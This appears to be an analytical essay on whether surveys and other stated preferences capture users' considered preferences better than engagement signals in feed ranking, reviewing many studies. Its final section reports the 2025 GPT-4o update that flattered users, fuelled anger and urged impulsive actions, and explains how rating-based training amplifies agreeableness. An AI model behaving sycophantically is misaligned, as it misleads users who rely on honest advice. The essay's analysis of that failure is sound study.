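In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people much longer to think. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 online who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages, and half from high-quality ones, such as fact-checkers. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed.

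Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but didn't engage with them any more than with the low-quality ones. The coins have an advantage over Milli and colleagues' question, because giving a coin to one post leaves fewer for the others, while people can say "yes" to any number of tweets. The coin and engagement tasks also differ in time pressure, as step C would require of a comparison between automatic and controlled responses. But they also measure different things, since the engagement task is about how people react to a post and the coin task is about what they want more of. A person can react to a post because she thinks it is rubbish.

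Kim and colleagues counted a participant as having a gap if she engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post one coin or none. They excluded the four people who had no gap and interviewed 20 of those who did, so the interviews can't show how common such gaps are. The survey isn't much better evidence of how common they are, although 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had one. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so someone who spread her coins evenly would give most posts just one, and a single reaction to a low-quality post would then count as a gap.

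In the roughly hour-long interviews, participants chose one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide this person's feed and then built it from 15 posts, leaving out any they thought didn't belong. Afterwards, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement each had received on Facebook.

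The feeds that participants built resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. The participants' feeds also put more trustworthy sources at the top. Participants talked mostly about balance and accuracy, and only five of the 20 mentioned entertainment. Most preferred their own feed, and one called the engagement feed a "war zone". This is unsurprising, because they had just spent time building their own feed and the engagement feed wasn't tailored to the fictional person at all. A real platform's feed would have been a stronger comparison.

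Unlike the stated-preference timeline on Twitter, these feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences needn't create echo chambers. However, they had deliberately put together a politically mixed set of posts, and their participants were choosing for someone else. One liberal participant said that, because the feed was for someone else, a conservative source was no reason to leave a post out. The researchers used fictional people partly so that participants wouldn't feel they had to make themselves look good. But people may well choose a more balanced feed for others than they would want for themselves.

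Four participants built feeds closer to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves working for a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but knew too little about American news sources to recognise which were trustworthy, so they picked posts that grabbed attention. They had thought about their choices but lacked the relevant information, so their feeds expressed stated preferences rather than considered ones.

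### Values and replies

A company could ask people about their values instead of about posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Users choose how much weight to give each value, a language model labels each post with the values it expresses, and the system ranks the posts accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected the values they had chosen.

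These feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. According to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, engagement ranking isn't neutral between values and may favour certain individualistic ones. But the feeds could also differ just because engagement ranking doesn't account for what a particular user values, which wouldn't mean it works against her values.

The mismatch appears to go further on X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

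Epstein and colleagues trace much of this mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they didn't. Replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them. The study is observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, partly confirmed that they did. He said that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and that ragebait became far less common after X gave much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts.

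This finding supports the critics' conclusion but not step C. Writing a reply takes more time and thought than a like does, so the most misleading signal was one of the more effortful ones. A company that followed the suggestion to rely more on deliberate behaviour would have given replies more weight and made the problem worse. The algorithm misinterpreted objections as requests for more, which it could also have done with a user who never acted on impulse.

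If Bier is right, X also improved its feed without surveying users, by changing how it used data on their behaviour. But it needed some reason beyond the replies themselves to treat angry replies as a bad sign.

Asking people about their values has its own drawbacks. Epstein's group has made a browser extension that re-ranks X by a user's stated values, but he worries that such feeds could do little more than echo people's tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). He told 404 Media that he suspects many people do want to see a diverse set of posts, though he said he had no data on this. Kim and colleagues' participants said something similar, at least when choosing for someone else, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants mostly turned down the other side's tweets when they saw them. People may sincerely value hearing from their opponents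 in general and still dislike most of what their opponents post. If so, asking people about their values would produce different feeds from asking the same people about posts.

### Articles people would ideally read

The largest experiment on this question is *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023). They first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked them how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. An ideal preference is what a person says she would like to choose, rather than what she tends to choose. Participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later.

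The researchers set aside ten articles that people had tended to rate differently on the two questions. They trained one model to predict actual preferences for these ten, and another to predict ideal preferences, from the "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation from the ten. Depending on the group, it was the article that the model of actual preferences ranked highest for them, the one that the model of ideal preferences ranked highest, or a random one. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

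Participants could accept the recommended article or have the researchers choose one of the ten at random, but everyone had to read the recommended one. This let the researchers compare reactions from all participants, not just those most eager to read it.

Both models did better than random recommendations on every measure. The table compares them for the 2,504 people who would have been recommended different articles by the two models. Answers are on a seven-point scale unless marked otherwise. The last column is estimated from the test statistics that Khambatta and colleagues report, assuming the two groups were about the same size.

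| | Actual | Ideal | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | +0.36 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
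| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

People who received ideal recommendations therefore enjoyed their articles less but felt better off. Whether they *were* better off depends partly on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would choose the article about the paternity scandal over the one with finance tips, unless the tips later save people enough worry to make up for the duller read.

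The ideal recommendations may also have been bound to score higher on some of these questions. The model picked articles that people would ideally want to read, and the researchers then asked whether reading them had made people better off. Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance probably says so because she thinks it would do her good. Asking her afterwards whether it did may just collect the same opinion again.

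The answers give this worry some support. The ideal group's "better off" ratings were 0.69 points higher than the actual group's before reading and 0.71 points higher after, so reading the article barely changed the gap. People may have been very good at forecasting how useful an article would be. Or they may have been judging the kind of article both times, for example by rating finance tips highly because that kind of article makes people better off.

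The other measures are further from the definition of an ideal preference. People won't necessarily pay more for articles they think they ought to read, or want to use the service again, but the ideal recommendations still came out ahead on both measures. These differences are only about a quarter as large as the one for feeling better off, though. The extra 35 cents a month is also hypothetical, and almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. It would be more convincing to go back to participants some weeks later, as Wilson and colleagues did with their posters, and ask whether the finance tips had been useful.

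The comparison may also have favoured the ideal model, because its recommendations had a much larger advantage in ideal preferences than the actual recommendations had in actual preferences. Khambatta and colleagues checked what the people in the first study would have received. On a 100-point scale, these people would ideally have wanted to read the ideal recommendation about 15 points more than the actual one, but they actually wanted to read the actual recommendation only about 4 points more than the ideal one.

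The experiment also doesn't quite compare considered answers with engagement. Both models learned from survey answers, one of them from answers to "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" A model trained on real clicks might have chosen different articles. The choice of whether to read the article was also unlike a click in a feed, because participants made it without being hurried, just after rating how helpful the recommendation was and how much better off it would make them. Even so, 60 percent of the ideal group preferred a random article to the one they had been rating, which is hard to attribute to automatic processing. Some of them presumably thought that finance tips would be good for them but decided, after consideration, that they would rather have a random article.

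A company would lose less engagement than the fall from 52 to 40 percent, because the two models recommended different articles to only 448 of the 898 people in the first study. If the same proportion held for all users, switching from actual to ideal preferences would lower the share who accept a recommendation by about six points rather than twelve. The drop would probably be smaller still with articles that hadn't been picked because the two preferences differed on them.

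### Does engagement have to fall?

Two field experiments changed people's real feeds for weeks. Both removed some of what engagement ranking tends to promote, so they give an idea of its possible downsides, although neither ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, one of the researchers describes an experiment conducted with George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension used a low threshold, hiding anything that at least two people in ten would be likely to find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

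An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where people spent about 9 percent less time a day and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. They partly offset the drop in time by spending more on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

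The fall in engagement doesn't show whether users were better or worse off, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for another task that involved reading similar posts, since people should ask for more if they find the posts unpleasant. By this measure, some of the toxic posts made people worse off, but the overall results were mixed. Toxicity therefore attracts clicks even when it doesn't benefit the reader, but we can't conclude that every hidden post would have made users worse off.

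In the other experiment, people seem to have enjoyed a less hostile feed more. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers call *diversified extremity*, reduced the influence of extreme users, who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

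Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and almost 80 percent after it. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did.

Users of the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more than the others. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes Brady as saying that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". The experiment isn't a strong test of this, because its engagement feed produced no significant gain in engagement for the diversified feed to lose. X's own algorithm did raise engagement in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, and a company with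 an algorithm that effective might lose more by replacing it. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* points to a larger project, Jonathan Stray and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which also reports reducing polarisation without losing engagement.

The two descriptions of the Bluesky experiment differ on what the diversified feed did. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says it only gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies, regardless of what they posted. If Kellogg Insight is right, a company could make a feed calmer without deciding what counts as toxic, which would be easier to defend to users who disagree about what is toxic.

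Kellogg Insight also reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, even though the engagement feed showed people more of them. Small groups of very active users do most of the posting and reacting, and the algorithm spreads what they react to. A user's feed can therefore be full of posts she doesn't want even if she has never clicked on anything against her better judgement. Step C concerns the gap between her own behaviour and her considered preferences, but some of what she dislikes in her feed may reflect other users' behaviour, whether automatic or deliberate.

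Reducing toxicity would also produce a different feed from asking users what they want. In the Twitter audit, the stated-preference timeline kept insults aimed at the other side because users said they wanted to see them. A filter like the browser extension hides insults from either side. A company that removed the insults users wanted to see would need a reason other than their answers, such as the effect on the people being insulted, or evidence that users would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

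## Do surveys record considered preferences?

The Twitter users who said they wanted to see insults aimed at the other side may have thought about their answers, or they may have answered as quickly as they would have tapped a like. Step D, the claim that surveys record controlled processing, assumes that people generally think before they answer. But the participants in most of the studies so far had agreed to sit down and answer a researcher's questions. A platform surveys people while they are scrolling, and it has to guess how everyone else would have answered.

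### From an answer to a ranking

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company uses surveys to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta randomly picks some viewing sessions and asks the user to answer one question about a video she has just seen, on a scale from 1 to 5: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a model to predict the probability of a yes. The model can then make a prediction for any user and any video, including the vast majority of cases in which Meta never asked. Meta modestly boosts videos with high predictions in the ranking and demotes those with low ones.

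Suppose a company predicts how likely a user is to watch each of two videos to the end, and how likely she is to say that it was worth her time. The simplest way to use the second prediction is to add it to the score with a weight, w.

| | Watches to the end | Says it was worth her time | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Documentary | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

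The clip scores 0.6 + 0.3w and the documentary scores 0.4 + 0.7w, where w is the weight on the survey, so the documentary ranks first only when w is above 0.5. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a similar sum at TikTok, which adds weighted predictions of several survey answers to its scores for actions such as likes and follows.

Real predictions are usually less decisive than those in the table. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from leaked documents, published sources and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If half of all answers are yes, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and well-calibrated predictions with that correlation have a standard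 deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Most predictions would lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the clip's prediction were 0.4 and the documentary's 0.6, w would have to exceed 1, rather than 0.5, to reverse the order. A company can therefore add a survey to its ranking and hardly change what people see.

Meta's model still relies on behavioural data. It takes the main system's existing predictions of user behaviour as inputs, so what it learns from the survey is largely how to interpret that behaviour. This is close to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommended.

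### What companies have reported

YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012 because it had learned that people often click on videos without really watching them. By 2021, it was also measuring "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give four or five. A model predicts the ratings that other viewers would have given, and YouTube checks the predictions against some real ratings kept out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook wrote in 2021 about predicting whether people would call a post "worth your time". Five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already using surveys about individual items.

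Meta has published more detailed results. Of the videos that its old rules identified as matching a user's interests, only 48.3 percent did so according to the user. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent and increased the share of true matches found from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

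Meta reported these figures itself, and we would expect ratings to improve when a company trains its ranking on answers to a question and then asks the same question again. The better ratings show that Meta can predict the answers, but not that users thought much about them. The user who watched forty videos might truthfully say that all of them matched her interests, but that would not mean they were good for her.

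It would be stronger evidence if surveys made people want to keep using a platform for years. Companies have some evidence of this kind for *quality scores*, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. So a two-week test can be wrong about the long-term effect.

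The evidence for surveys is thinner. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues claim in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, but they acknowledge in their discussion of surveys that they know of no clear public evidence for this. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues attribute a 0.01 percent increase in long-term retention to a better design for their survey model.

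### Choosing a question for its results

Companies also have to decide what to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large video feed, collecting between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each across 18 countries. The first was how well the video matched the user's interests, the second was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third was how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then tested whether the answers to each question helped predict which users returned the next day.

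| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues built a ranking model on it, which slightly increased sessions per user and reduced reports and other negative feedback over 14 days. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish longer-term value to users.

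This is a strange way to choose a question if the aim is to record considered preferences. Someone who hates how often she opens the app should honestly answer that she is very likely to return, and so should Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that a moreish visit can bring people back within hours, and a prediction about the next day can't reliably separate that effect from the effect of a useful visit.

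It is therefore unclear why answers to "worth your time" don't predict who returns. They may be mostly noise, or they may contain information about welfare that return visits lack. They aren't pure noise, because people who rated a type of video highly on this question also tended to rate it highly on the question about returning (a correlation of 0.63). But some people may give high ratings whatever the question, which could also produce a correlation.

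Companies also choose survey questions with results other than retention in mind. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find one whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. A company can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision to demote content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers were correlated with other measures of misinformation. Users still give their own answers, but the company has chosen the question whose answers support what it already wanted to do.

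### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Surveys aren't the only explicit signal a company can use to interpret behaviour. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt developed a statistical method for Twitter that relies on a button users press to see a kind of tweet less often. They assume that a tweet's value to the user can't be observed directly, but that pressing the button is strong evidence that the value was low. The method can then use the combination of people's other actions on tweets to infer which of the remaining tweets they probably didn't value either.

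A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose people press the button on one tweet in a thousand. They reply to 2 percent of all tweets but to 5 percent of those on which they press the button. They like 10 percent of all tweets but only 1 percent of those. Assume that people press the button only on tweets they don't value, and that it is a matter of chance which of those tweets they press it on. The tweets with a press are then a fair sample of unvalued tweets, and

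P(unvalued | reply) / P(unvalued) = P(reply | unvalued) / P(reply) = 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5.

A reply makes it two and a half times as likely that the user didn't value the tweet, and a like makes it a tenth as likely. If a user doesn't value 10 percent of tweets overall, she doesn't value 25 percent of those she replies to and 1 percent of those she likes. The company can apply these figures to the 999 tweets in every thousand on which nobody pressed anything. X might have discovered this way that many replies were objections.

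The assumptions are demanding, though. Someone in a bad mood may be more likely both to reply and to press the button, which would make replies look worse than they are. The people who press it may also be unusual. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44 percent didn't know the site had a "Not interested" button. Some people use such buttons strategically, for instance by reporting posts to stop others from seeing them.

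Even so, rare signals seem useful. An internal Facebook analysis from 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. When Facebook added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, based partly on clicks on the small X that hides a post, answers to "worth your time" improved by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. This is better evidence than Meta's higher ratings for Reels, because Facebook trained the model on one signal and checked the result with another.

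### Who answers, and how

Most people can ignore a survey by scrolling past it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant users are asked whether they liked a video. Among the keen users, 20 percent answer, and 80 percent of those say yes. Among the reluctant users, 2 percent answer, and 40 percent of those say yes. The company receives 220 answers, and 168 of them, or 76 percent, are yes. If everyone had answered, and the share saying yes in each group had stayed the same, the figure would have been 60 percent.

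Yu and colleagues correct for this by predicting how likely each user is to answer and dividing by that probability. Each keen user's answer then counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each reluctant user's 1/0.02 = 50 times:

(160 × 5 + 8 × 50) / (200 × 5 + 20 × 50) = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60 percent.

The correction assumes that the reluctant users who answer are like those who don't. But the moments when people answer could easily differ from the moments when they don't. A user absorbed in her feed may swipe past the question and answer only when her attention has started to wander. Her answers might then be fairly thoughtful, but they would leave out the time she spent absorbed, which critics of engagement worry about most.

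People who do answer may not think first, and Yu and colleagues concede that some may answer at random. Random answers can narrow the gap between two videos without changing which one ranks higher. Suppose 30 percent of people tap yes or no at random. A video that 80 percent of people would really endorse gets 0.7 × 80 + 15 = 71 percent yes answers, and one that 20 percent would endorse gets 29 percent, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 42.

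An answer based on a momentary feeling is a bigger problem, because it may favour the same videos that clicks do. Bakhshi and colleagues ask their question immediately after the video, while the user's emotional response is fresh, so that she doesn't have to rely on memory. A hedonist might approve of this timing, but it makes the answer more like an affective reaction and less like a considered preference. They also report that the answers share little information with likes, comments and other engagement signals. This shows that the answers differ from engagement, but not that they record considered preferences, since random tapping would also differ from engagement.

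Before the question launched, eight people each spent about half an hour in an interview, thinking aloud as they answered it. They generally understood the question and could tell it apart from the other two. But explaining an answer to an interviewer requires deliberation, whereas users can tap an answer on a screen without having to deliberate.

The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. If YouTube's star ratings follow this pattern, most watch time would count as valued, and the measure would hardly differ from watch time itself. In one of its surveys, YouTube tried to avoid this by using a scale from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". That spreads the answers out, but a user who found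 a video merely pleasant has to choose between the two lowest options.

The participants had also seen people answer differently when a company asked whether a post made *them* angry than when it asked whether the post would make *people* angry. Asking about others spares users some embarrassment, much as Kim and colleagues' fictional people did, but users are then partly guessing about strangers. Keeping answers private doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hsee's participants chose what was easy to justify even though nobody had asked them to justify anything.

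### When people say one thing and do another

*Hypothetical bias* is economists' term for the difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give an example from a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated their chance of working two years later if their health were good and if it were poor. Their answers implied that poor health would make them about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. Estimates of this effect based on what people actually did by 2018 were smaller.

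The term "hypothetical bias" implies that the survey answer is the mistake, whereas critics of engagement conclude from the same kind of gap between answers and behaviour that the behaviour is. In the retirement example, the answers were clearly the mistake, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour. But a user who says that a video wasn't worth her time isn't predicting anything, so watching another one doesn't prove her wrong. Hypothetical bias is therefore a problem mainly for questions that ask for predictions, such as how likely she is to return.

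Hypothetical questions about preferences or predictions can also mislead by leaving out information that people would have when making a real choice. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, warn that researchers often leave out such information. For example, "Do you want to see more posts like this?" omits what the user would see less of. However, Manski and Mullahy expect to learn more about people's preferences from hypothetical choices than from real ones. A real choice shows only that someone liked an option at least as much as the others available to her, and in a feed, the algorithm has picked those others.

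Answers can also be useful without being accurate. Méango and colleagues imagine asking job-seekers how likely they are to accept various jobs. One says 90 percent every time, and another says 90 percent if the wage is high and 10 percent otherwise. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay. Similarly, if a user calls only science videos worth her time, a company could learn that she values them more than other videos, even if it doesn't believe she wants a feed full of them.

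Asking people *why* they decided something is riskier. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants read the product description, followed by an AI-generated summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product at each stage. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far it moved the ratings in its own direction, and asked participants to rank the sources by helpfulness.

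Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it had more influence in about 27 or 28 percent. The source they ranked as more helpful was also the more influential one about two-thirds of the time. In most of the other cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had more influence.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the measure of influence may exaggerate the mismatch. If the summary comes first and the reviews then confirm it, everything they have in common is counted as the summary's influence. The reviews may still have been helpful, because they gave the participant a reason to trust what she had just read. Wang and colleagues also asked which source was helpful, which isn't quite the same as asking which one changed her mind. Their result is a reason to be careful with questions such as "What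 kept you watching tonight?", because a user may name the posts she respects. This is less of a problem when asking whether she was glad she watched, since she can know that without knowing what caused it.

### Questions that invite more thought

A company could wait before asking users about a session. Some platforms ask at the start of the next one, according to Cunningham and colleagues. By then, the urge to see another video has passed, and the user knows how tired she was the next morning. But she is relying on memory, which gives too much weight to the most intense and final moments of an experience, and she has just opened the app because she wants to watch something. The survey also reaches only people who come back, so it misses any night bad enough to make someone delete the app. A message sent the next afternoon would reach more of those who left, though many would ignore it.

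A fixed budget makes people consider what they would have to give up, as Kim and colleagues' ten coins did. A company could ask a user to divide her next 20 videos among comedy, science and posts by friends, so that five more science videos would mean five fewer of something else. The question "Do you want to see more posts like this?" leaves out that trade-off. However, she still wouldn't know how she would feel after watching 20 videos, ten of them about science. She may choose the mix that sounds most respectable, and would probably give a better answer after trying it for a week, with the freedom to change it.

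When people can write instructions for their feed in plain language, they can express preferences that no rating scale allows for. A user might write, "Nothing that makes me angry after ten at night, and never hide anything from my sister." Kim and colleagues point out that a company can't ask about every post, and that answers about a few posts may not apply to others. An instruction covers posts that don't exist yet, but it leaves much open, such as what to do when her sister posts something at eleven that makes her angry. The company's software has to resolve such conflicts, and may do so in a way she wouldn't have chosen. Showing her a few posts that her instruction would have removed last week would let her correct the instruction, and might also make her think harder about what she wants.

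The main difficulty with all of these designs is the effort they require from users. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users touch the existing controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Workshop participants thought that AI assistants could make written instructions practical, but doubted that people who ignore a button would write a sentence. The settings people end up with also may not reflect any decision, so a setting that someone has never touched is weaker evidence of what she wants than a click. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on the option to hide like counts, which 0.72 percent of people turned on when it was off by default and 35 percent left on when it was on by default.

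One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find or reminding people about them, and Braghieri and colleagues found that most Facebook users changed the pages they followed when prompted. A company could therefore ask for a few careful answers a year and use them to interpret thousands of quick ones, just as the quick ones help it interpret clicks.

### Checking that an answer is considered

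Meta, TikTok and YouTube check whether they can predict survey answers, and Bakhshi and colleagues also check whether the answers predict behaviour. To validate a survey as a measure of considered preferences, a company would have to test whether people stand by their answers after considering the relevant information.

To test whether its surveys record considered preferences, a company could randomly assign users to two groups. One group would get the usual question straight after a video. The other would get it the next day, with a reminder of what they had watched, how long they had stayed and when they had meant to stop. If the two groups gave much the same answers, the quick question would be good enough. The company should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the labels on the scale or the order of the options. A considered preference should change when the user learns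 that she watched for an hour, but not when "good" becomes the second-lowest option instead of the middle one.

If people's quick and slow answers differed, the slow ones wouldn't necessarily be right. Wilson's students were less happy with their posters after analysing their reasons, so the company should give people time and facts without asking them to defend their answers. It could then rank each person's feed by her quick answers for two weeks and by her slow answers for another two, in random order, and let her choose which to keep. She should choose in advance and away from the feed, because otherwise she might pick the one that is harder to stop using even if it isn't better for her.

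Measures of general well-being are probably too insensitive to show whether a better survey question helps users. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking that was meant to favour "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A better survey question would presumably have a smaller effect, so a company could replace a careless question with a careful one and see no change in its users' measured well-being, whether or not the new question helped them.

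## Do user ratings of AI assistants reflect what is good for users?

Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chat assistant such as ChatGPT whether she should apologise. The assistant replies that she did nothing wrong, and she taps the thumbs-up button. Her tap is an explicit judgement, so unlike watching a video, it is a stated preference. But it takes about a second, and it may mean that she found the reply useful or just that she enjoyed hearing she was right. She also can't yet know how things will turn out with her sister.

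Developers use ratings like hers to train their assistants. If step D were true of these ratings, assistants that learn from them should avoid many of the problems of feeds that learn from clicks.

### How ratings train an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of ideal replies, and then has it write its own replies. The company scores these replies using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

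A common way to produce such scores is to show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. The developer then fits a score, r, to each reply so that

P(people prefer reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If people prefer an agreeable reply to a balanced one 60 percent of the time, the agreeable reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A thumbs-up rates only one reply, but a developer can still train a model to predict it, much as Meta predicts its users' survey answers.

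Training can turn raters' slight preference for a reply into a model that gives it almost every time. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable one of two replies 60 percent of the time, and the model used to write each reply half the time. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the way it wrote before. If β is the strength of this penalty, training that fully succeeds will in theory multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable reply 98 percent of the time.

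People don't prefer agreement indiscriminately, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyses three collections of human judgements about assistants' replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. If raters rewarded agreement only when it was warranted, such as when a user really did nothing wrong, developers would have little to worry about.

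### The flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late that Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

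The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as those to the model's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while the ratings signal scores the agreeable one 0.4 higher. The balanced reply scores 0.1 higher overall if the ratings count half as much as the main signal, but the agreeable reply scores 0.1 higher if they count equally. OpenAI didn't disclose the real weights and says only that user feedback probably amplified the problem, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

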